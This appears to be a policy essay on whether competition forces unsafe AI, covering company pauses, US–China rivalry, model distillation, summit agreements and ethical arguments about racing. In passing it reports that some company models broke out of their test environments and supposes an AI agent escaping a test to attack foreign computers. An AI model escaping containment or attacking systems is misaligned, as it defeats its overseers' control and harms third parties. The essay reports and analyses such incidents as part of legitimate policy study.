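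This is a serious weakness in any voluntary scheme. Yet METR's first big finding embarrassed Anthropic, which had invited it, and that is hard to explain if Anthropic had already captured METR. It would be a tougher test if evaluators objected to a valuable release, because nobody outside the company could make it heed them.

### Did the companies refute the race premise?

The case that AI companies can slow down despite competition is stronger than it would have been a year earlier. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days in September, while Anthropic and Google were close behind. It also gave up going public in 2026. By 17 November, OpenAI's newest model was roughly tied with Anthropic's on Epoch's index.

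Anthropic delayed pretraining although no law required it and, by its own account, no incident forced it. In February it had dropped its promise to pause, so it was no longer committed to taking this precaution. Its share price, which had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before, rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but the rise is not what we would expect if investors always punished caution.

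OpenAI's pauses are the weaker part of this case. A company whose models have broken out of their test environment has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and damage to its own systems, even if it has no competitors. These pauses show only that race pressure did not outweigh a danger that had already become obvious.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence, but outsiders cannot tell what the company would have done otherwise. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Evaluators with access to the company's training schedule could settle the question.

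### Or did they confirm it?

The best evidence of race pressure is the difference between the 14 days Anthropic chose to wait before using a new model to build its successors and the two months or more that Amodei thinks every developer should wait. Anthropic could lawfully wait two months on its own, so antitrust law does not explain its choice. The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace with rivals. This is about as close as outsiders can get to measuring race pressure in days, though Amodei described the 14-day wait as a first step that Anthropic may extend.

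The companies also asked to be bound by rules, as the Staffordshire potteries had done. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed pacing AI through collective action and government measures that "shift incentives". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Both could have slowed down further in November but released new models instead.

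Critics can dismiss any pause as too short, so they need to decide in advance what would change their minds. A reasonable standard would be a pause about as long as the company's lead over its nearest rival, since the company could take a shorter one without losing first place. None of the 2026 pauses clearly met that standard. Anthropic would meet it by extending its delay to several months while OpenAI trained a better model.

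The companies asked to be bound by rules because they expected rules to change what they and their rivals do, so their request does not support the claim that unsafe AI is inevitable.

### Were they trying to avoid harsher rules?

Some critics think the calls to slow down were mainly about regulation. Trent described the word "frontier" in these calls as a moat around the companies already there. *Anthropic Armageddon*, in the Washington Examiner, argues that rules designed for Anthropic would be barriers to entry, because Anthropic can afford to comply with complicated rules and a ten-person start-up cannot. The timing is consistent with this view. Lotz reported that, after the November elections, power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. Voluntary steps might persuade lawmakers that little regulation was needed.

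The content of Amodei's proposals fits this explanation less well, because a company that mainly feared harsh rules would be unlikely to ask for them. He wants the government to be able to block both the release of a model and the training of a new one. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he had already called for government power to block dangerous models in June. That was before most of the incidents and the July letter.

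Anthropic might still prefer rules that suit it. Karpf notes that Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does, which would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. The objection about start-ups is weaker, because the main requirements would apply only to frontier models, which a ten-person company does not train. Limits on freely downloadable models or chip exports would affect many more businesses.

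The companies probably had mixed motives, and finding the main one would not settle whether competition forces unsafe AI. If fear of Congress did make Anthropic delay its training, then the prospect of a law outweighed some of the pressure from rivals. But the delay would probably end once the threat had passed, whether or not the safety work was finished.

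## Are the United States and China racing, and toward what?

In September 2026, President Trump refused to slow AI companies down because he wanted to keep the American lead over China. People who talk about an AI race between the two countries may mean any of four contests, each of which would leave different evidence: to build AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to use it in war, or to sell the chips and models other countries depend on.

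| Contest | What the winner would have | What would show that a government is competing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI | The first AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks | A national target for AGI, computing power gathered in one programme, secrecy |
| Economic adoption | More productive factories, offices and hospitals | Subsidies and targets for using AI, and a rising share of firms that use it |
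| Military AI | Better weapons and faster decisions in war | Budgets, weapons orders, and rules on what AI may do without approval |
| Chips and market share | Foreign customers and control over supplies | Export controls, help for exporters, and which models foreign customers choose |

Coming second matters far more in some of these races than in others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think reaching AGI or superintelligence second would be a disaster. They expect the leader's AI to take over most AI research, so even a small lead would keep growing. They think the leader could then develop weapons that would disarm every rival at little cost.

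Reaching superintelligence first might not give a country a lasting advantage. An article for the Lowy Institute predicts that if American developers reach it, Chinese developers will follow closely. The United States would then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless its advantage were decisive at once. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

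Both countries can benefit from adopting AI, since a Chinese factory that uses it to find faulty parts takes nothing from an American hospital that uses it to read scans. A government that wants adoption also has less reason to accept dangerous AI, because people stop using tools that visibly fail. Evidence that China is working hard to spread AI through its economy therefore does little to support the race premise.

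### What do American leaders want?

American companies are openly trying to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building it before authoritarian states do.

The US government's aims are less consistent. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This is clear evidence that some people in Washington wanted a race, but the commission only advises Congress. The Biden administration had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that after the release of ChatGPT, key officials came to worry that China might reach AGI first and gain lasting dominance.

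The Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", but several of its officials doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a contest for market share.

A government that believed the first country to build AGI would dominate the world should want to keep chips away from its rival, while one competing for customers should want to sell them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the US administration let Nvidia resume sales of one type of chip to China in 2025, which angered national security experts in Washington. The administration later allowed sales of a better chip, the H200, under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United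 States has not consistently raced either. In November 2026 the United States tightened the restrictions again, just before a summit with China, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Military competition is easier to see in the budget. The Defense Department's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Scale AI was selling to the Pentagon at the time, so Wang had a commercial interest in the claim.

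### What do Chinese leaders want?

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that Washington had misread China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near and thought current methods probably would not be enough to reach it. The country's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and mainly wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. The government was supplying computing power and data to firms of all sizes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that the race to AGI was among American companies.

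Ó hÉigeartaigh and several co-authors returned to the subject in an April 2026 paper, and one of them summarised much of it in the article for Transformer. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 mentions AGI, but says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through many industries and did not belong only to whoever had them first.

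The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and people use it in various ways. Zhu Songchun, who directs an AGI institute in Beijing, thinks that true AGI would need a body that can act on the physical world. A Chinese scientist who promises to build AGI may therefore mean robots, while an American would mean a very capable language model.

Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. They did not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they thought it was far from clear that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

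American claims about secret Chinese programmes have also been unreliable. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

### The case that China is racing anyway

A country can take part in a race to AGI without a government programme if its companies are racing, as American ones are. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. If the actions of OpenAI and Anthropic are enough to count the United States as racing, China should count too.

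Published plans also cannot rule out a secret programme like the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Chinese officials do not debate policy in open hearings, so outsiders have to infer their aims from public messages and changes to the rules.

Supporters of Ó hÉigeartaigh's view can reply that AGI probably needs very large data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory. Transformer reports no concerted attempt by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power. Chinese companies have also had far less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

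But Chinese companies may spend less because they cannot buy the chips. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman, who supports chip controls, quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. The chip shortage may also explain the emphasis on adoption. Kwan Yee Ng, who works for an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that because Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and less capital, betting everything on scale would make little sense for them. If the chip shortage is the main reason, China's aims could change quickly once its chips improve.

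Most of this evidence also dates from before the summer of 2026, when AI began to speed up AI research noticeably. Chinese leaders who doubted in 2025 that AGI was near may think differently now. Rendall and colleagues qualified their claim that China was not obviously behaving like a competitor with the words "at any rate in public".

On balance, Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right about China's government, and his critics seem to be right about some of its companies. China's leaders have chosen adopting AI as their main goal, and nobody has produced good evidence of a national programme to reach AGI first. Several Chinese developers do want to build AGI, and the government has not stopped them.

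### Copying American models

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

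Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation during talks in July as standard practice. An unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

If the accusation is true, Chinese companies badly want to match American products. That supports the idea of a race for customers, and perhaps for AGI, since a company that wanted AGI would copy too. But any company that sells AI would like a cheap way to catch up, so we can't infer from the copying which goal the Chinese companies have.

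Distillation also affects what would happen if the United States slowed down. Suppose American developers lead by three months and stop for six. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they end up three months ahead. If they move at only half speed without new American models to copy, the two sides end up level. The more Chinese developers rely on copying, as the officials say they do, the less dangerous an American pause would be. But Chinese developers would probably put more effort into their own research once they had no better models to copy, so they might not stay at half speed.

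### How far behind is China?

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* gives the most recent estimate, from 3 December 2026, of the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. It calculates the gap from benchmark scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

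How far China lags behind the United States depends on which skill researchers measure. In October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models were further behind in cybersecurity. In June, Sacks had put China's overall lag at six to nine months.

Raschka's method also leaves out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Claude Mythos more than three months before the public could buy a version of it. If Anthropic again has a model several months ahead of what it sells, China is more than three months behind. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, though they usually have less reason to hold them back.

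The gap in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. It estimated that Horinger had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

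This comparison covers only two sites. China could spread its computing over many smaller data centres, and its companies can rent capacity abroad or buy smuggled chips. Still, one of China's biggest sites would probably be larger if the country had chips to spare.

Chinese developers may be only months behind despite having much less computing power, because following takes less of it than leading. They can see which methods worked, use published research and learn from American models. The computing gap could matter more if AI comes to do most AI research, because a country with more chips could then run more AI researchers and might turn a lead of a few months into a much longer one. That would support the dominance doctrine's account of how leads grow, but not its claim that the leader could disarm everybody else.

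### Why do small and large gaps both lead to calls for speed?

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. The reasoning is that when a rival is close behind, any rule that delays the leader by a few months could end its lead.

Trump cited a large American lead when he refused to slow AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more careful argument in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" that it could later "cash in" by spending extra time on safety. Once it was clearly going to win, he argued, it could offer China and others a deal.

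People who accept the dominance doctrine can hold both positions without contradiction. They think the outcome depends on who is ahead, and by how much, when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Nobody knows when that will happen, so a longer lead is always better. But then their conclusion is the same whatever the size of the gap, so they cannot use Raschka's estimate, or any other, as evidence for it.

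Aschenbrenner's version includes a condition for slowing down, which makes it more useful, but only if someone specifies how large the lead must be and how much of it to give up. The size of the lead is a good indication of how long one side can pause alone without falling behind, but it doesn't help much in judging whether that side would use the time well.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work anyway. China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, or refuse its terms afterwards. An American monopoly could help someone set up a dictatorship at home. The plan also needs a government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

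*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that some analysts saw DeepSeek's success as a reason to hold China back with export controls, rather than as a reason for the United States to go faster. Export controls can lengthen a lead without shortening anyone's safety tests, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry and to distrust American offers to cooperate.

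Misjudging the gap between the United States and China can do harm, as the missile gap showed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points to evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI. It recommends tracking how much electricity China's data centres use, how many chips smugglers bring in and who the leading researchers are. Tracking these would also be the best way to notice if China started a large AGI programme.

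### How did China respond to the calls to slow down?

Amodei's September essay called for agreements with authoritarian countries but also said that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. TechRadar's article on *Pacing the Frontier* reports that China's government described the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

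Guo objected more to the hostility than to the idea of limits, but did not offer to slow down. A Chinese official had reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wanted democracies to keep denying China advanced chips, which would have weakened China's negotiating position each year. Less than two weeks later, Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

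Trump's refusal and China's objection do not fit the view that each government would gladly slow down if it could trust the other. Neither had yet proposed to the other a limit on the pace of AI.

### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Documents from both governments record some of what they agreed on AI, but the rest is known only from what one side said afterwards.

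| Understanding | Meeting | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold a regular dialogue on AI | September | Written statements from both governments |
| Set up a channel for reporting AI incidents | September | Written statements from both governments |
| Keep AI under human control | November | China's account of the talks |
| Set joint guardrails for AI | November | Trump's remarks and news reports |
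| Keep people involved in military decisions made with AI | November | An interview with the US Treasury Secretary |

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of the September results. The dialogue is to cover the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel, though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

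The two sides used different names for the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list has "AI". The difference is minor, but it shows why one government's statement is weak evidence of what the other accepted.

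An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent broke out of an American test and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation might persuade Chinese officials that it was an accident. Neither country has to slow its AI development to set up the channel, which is probably why they could agree on it.

The November understanding about weapons would matter more if it held. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). These rules differ because the second would let AI act alone in minor operations, and nobody has defined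 which operations are major.

*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Compliance would be hard to verify even with a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside whether software waits for an officer's approval. Even if it does, an officer with three seconds to decide may approve everything.

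The understanding does address one danger that Rendall and colleagues describe. They fear that a race would encourage governments, especially weaker ones that were losing ground, to hand over decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", that partly automated the decision to launch. Chinese and American leaders both have reason to avoid a war that neither chose, so a shared rule may suit both sides even if neither can fully check that the other is following it.

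### Does the race premise need China to be racing?

American leaders who believe that China is close to AGI and would use it against them will feel race pressure even if they are wrong. The geopolitical version of the race premise therefore does not depend on China's actual aims if it only predicts that the United States will hurry. Fear of a German bomb was enough to start the Manhattan Project, although Germany never came close to building one.

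People who say the United States and China are racing usually also mean that the United States *has* to hurry, because China would otherwise overtake it. Whether that is true depends on how long the United States would pause, how far ahead it is, and what China would do in the meantime.

China's aims hardly matter for a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay was shorter than even the smallest estimate of the American lead, and other American companies kept working. Even if every American developer paused for a year, China's aims would matter less than either side in the dispute tends to assume. Moonshot and DeepSeek would go on improving their models because better models attract more customers. Unless they depended heavily on copying, they would probably take the lead within the year, even if nobody in the Chinese government cared about AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence therefore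 does not show that the United States could safely stop for a long time on its own.

His evidence matters much more for step 4 of the race premise, that rivals cannot make binding agreements. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would refuse a limit on the most powerful models, or sign one and cheat. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals would give up much less by accepting a limit, since it could keep spreading the models it already has. If China's leaders mean what they wrote in their plans, the two countries may be closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, and a limit that each could verify would have a fair chance.

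An agreement would still have to survive the two countries' military and commercial rivalry. China would probably want access to chips in return, and American officials see that access as a military matter. Both governments want their companies to win foreign customers, and each may suspect that a safety rule is meant to hold back its exports. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with research on how to keep AI under control, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon.

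Aims can also change. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing. The evidence that China is not racing to AGI is reasonably good for 2025 and early 2026, but relying on it for several years without checking again would be risky.

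## Who is responsible, and does talk of a race create one?

Many people who build AI they consider dangerous say that somebody worse would build it if they stopped. An article in Time describes the fear that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one might control the future. The argument uses a prediction about competition as a moral defence, which can fail even if the prediction is right.

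### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

The replaceability argument has four premises:

1. If we do not build this system, somebody else will.
2. They will build it about as soon as we would have.
3. Their system will be at least as dangerous as ours.
4. Building something is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.

If all four are true, we do nothing wrong by building it. To conclude that we *ought* to build it, we would also have to show that the other system would be more dangerous than ours.

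The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such arguments in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if the country did no such research but points out, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover noted that people could use this excuse for almost anything, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. But he thought anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

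Glover first dealt with the weaker claim that one person makes only a tiny difference. In his example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager notices one missing bean, and each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. A researcher who makes a dangerous AI model arrive a few hours sooner is in much the same position as a bandit.

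The claim that one person makes *no* difference is harder to answer, and Glover mostly answered it by looking at side effects. A scientist who refuses a weapons job could do useful research that the person who takes it might never have done. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues and slow what Glover called a spiral, in which each person who joins makes others more likely to join. But if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has almost no chance of other work, the side effects may favour taking the job. In that case, Glover thought we should accept the argument.

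Critics of this view say that consequences are not all that matters. *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College teaching summary of the essay, gives the fairness objection that failing to do one's part is bad even if it adds nothing to anyone else's burden. Another objection is about integrity. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but offer to free nineteen if a passing traveller shoots one. Williams thought it was not obvious that the traveller should agree. Glover replied that a traveller who refused would be putting their own moral purity ahead of other people's lives.

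Even if Glover is right about the traveller, the example gives AI companies less support than it seems to. The traveller knows what will happen after a refusal. A company that builds dangerous AI to prevent something worse is relying on its own forecast, and it makes money if people believe that forecast.

### When replacement is only partial

The second and third premises are the weakest for a frontier developer. Suppose two reckless laboratories are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe whichever wins. A careful laboratory, whose own AI would carry a 5 percent risk, is deciding whether to compete. If it does, and all three are equally likely to win, the overall risk falls to about 12 percent. But if its entry makes the other two hurry and raises their risk to 20 percent, the overall risk returns to 15 percent. If they copy its safety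 methods instead and their risk falls to 10 percent, the overall risk is about 8 percent.

Whether a careful company does any good depends largely on how its rivals respond, and Amodei and his critics disagree about that response when they argue over a race to the top. Rivals can respond harmfully even when the careful company has released nothing. OpenAI reportedly rushed out ChatGPT partly because it had heard about Anthropic's chatbot.

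A group of companies is also harder to replace than a single one. Kagan (2011) describes cases in which the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, though no one person's action seems to make a difference. Each leading AI company can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, but if they all stopped together, nobody of equal ability could immediately take over. Each company is therefore responsible for whether it tries to arrange a joint halt, even if stopping alone would be useless.

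Competitive pressure may excuse a company for building a model that three rivals are about to build, but not for skipping a two-day test or hiding test results. It is also a poor excuse for a company that lobbies against a rule that would bind all its competitors too. The Staffordshire pottery firms could credibly blame competition partly because they had asked Parliament to intervene.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses companies that might mistreat digital copies of human minds and justify it as necessary to keep up with competitors. It says this justification has a "perversely self-fulfilling character". If every company acts on it, together they create the competition that each gives as its reason, much of which would disappear if they all ignored it.

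### The security dilemma

The same thing can happen between states. In a security dilemma, one state takes a step to protect itself, a rival sees the step as a threat, and the rival's response leaves both less safe, even if neither wants a conflict. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950.

AI is especially prone to this because outsiders can rarely tell defensive work from offensive work. A model trained to find flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. Even a plan to build a lead and then use it to work on safety looks to a rival like a plan to get ahead and stay there.

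Werner's Palladium magazine essay *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) describes such a loop between the United States and China. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. The export limits are fairly good evidence of retaliation. The fund is weaker evidence because it was the third in a decade, so China had begun investing well before the American restrictions.

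Werner is mainly concerned that when American AI companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, Chinese leaders hear it too. If those leaders believe it and know they are behind, they have a reason to race. They also have a reason to stop everyone from advancing, for instance by disrupting chip production in Taiwan, which could start a war.

Talk of a race can create one only if the rival was not already racing, believes the talk and changes course. The evidence on China's aims suggests that its government was not racing to AGI in 2025, and there is no good public evidence that it has changed course since. Talk of a race could therefore still draw China into one, but has not yet done so. The process has gone further in the United States, where the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely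 noted that the commission did not cite evidence that China's government wanted AGI for a decisive advantage. Mateusz, who recounts this in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks the proposal could trigger the race that the commission claimed to be answering.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates two questions that people often confuse: whether countries and companies are racing, and whether racing is good for them. Several cities may be rushing to haul wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, but their rush doesn't show that the horses contain treasure rather than soldiers. People who use the race to justify endangering others need to show that racing is good for the racers, not just that everyone is doing it.

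### Who gains from calling it a race?

Werner argues that AI companies and their investors benefit from fear of China. It helps them avoid unwanted regulation, and appealing to it is one of the few ways to win support for public spending from both American parties. Her example is a newspaper article in which Sam Altman called for huge investment in AI infrastructure. Altman wrote of what "we" must do, and Werner observes that "we" seemed to mean both Altman and the United States.

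Technology companies invoked competition with China before the current AI boom. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included the warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

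None of this makes the companies insincere or wrong. Werner found deep conviction in the early writings of Altman and Amodei, and she agrees that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage. But a company's stake in a claim is a reason to ask for better evidence, much as the Air Force's stake in missiles was a reason to check its estimates of the Soviet arsenal.

### The case for racing

Advocates of racing start from the dominance doctrine, the belief that reaching superintelligence second would be a disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead and then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. Advocates usually add that China would race whatever the United States did.

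*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out two further arguments for speed before opposing it. The first is that AI could cure diseases and make people richer, and delay would postpone these benefits. The second is that slowing AI could also slow safety work, because safety researchers learn most from the most capable models and may need such models to help with the research.

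Grace (2022) reports in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that some friends think racing will probably end in disaster but still favour it. They reason that if a rival is going to build the technology anyway, even a small chance of a better future under their own side's control is worth fighting for.

Grace answers with a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. A side that does the same has an even chance of winning. A side that works only on safety is sure to lose, but half the benefit of its work reaches the rival. Working only on safety is the better choice here, even though the rival would make somewhat worse use of victory. The result depends on the rival adopting the other side's safety research, and Grace's friends doubt that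 it would.

Mateusz identifies another weak point, which is that an AI lead would have to be enormous for the United States to impose its will on China without unacceptable losses. The United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far more powerful than its opponents. A smaller lead might produce only a tense standoff like the Cold War. The comparison is imperfect because neither war involved a technology that could do most human work, but it does show that a country can be far ahead of an opponent and still fail to control it.

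### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in a country's own interest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs in three steps. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
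| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects dangers that would remain even if researchers learned to make AI do what its users intend. A government could misuse such AI, or attack a rival that was about to build it. Racing also leaves less time for safety research, since if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

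The second change reflects doubts about whether winning the race would bring dominance. Dominance might require a lead of many generations instead of one, and a rival that fell behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centre. The last change adds the benefits of joint safety research and enforceable agreements.

Only the order of the numbers matters. In the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does, and better if the rival races. If the rival holds back, holding back too becomes the best reply only once cooperation brings benefits of its own. The argument therefore works only if step 4 of the race premise, that rivals cannot make binding agreements, is false or can be made false. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that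 holding back makes a rival less likely to do so.

Abiri argues against a narrower idea, that a country should drop safety rules now and restore them after winning. That plan makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes. Abiri disputes the first condition by citing a public ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in about a year.

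Those figures slightly exaggerate how much the gap has narrowed, because gaps on a test shrink as the best models approach full marks. But China was only months behind in late 2026, so the point holds for now. This also gives less reason to fear regulation, since a country that loses its lead in a few months can probably regain it just as fast. Self-improving AI could change that by making leads last.

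Abiri also argues that good rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. That is plausible for liability and testing standards, but much less so for a rule that makes developers wait several months, which is the kind of rule the race premise is mainly about.

### Three policies from one premise

Some people who accept the race premise want their own side to win, and others want rules that bind everyone. A third group, which includes MIRI, wants to ban the most powerful AI because it doubts that any amount of care would make such a system safe in time.

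Whether anyone would want to break a ban depends on how dangerous people think the technology is. A ban may seem the hardest of the three to keep, because a cheat could have the whole market, but Grace points out that no treaty is needed to stop people eating sand, since hardly anybody wants to. If building a superintelligence were almost certain to kill its builders, governments would mainly need to know that. If they thought the risk was 10 percent and the prize was world leadership, they would need inspectors and penalties.

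Evidence about the danger could therefore move people from one policy to another even if they never changed their minds about competition.

### Is it fair to call the premise deterministic?

The charge of determinism is mostly unfair to people who propose laws or treaties, because their predictions are conditional, like a doctor's warning that an infection will spread unless the patient takes antibiotics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a risk analysis, says that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome of competition.

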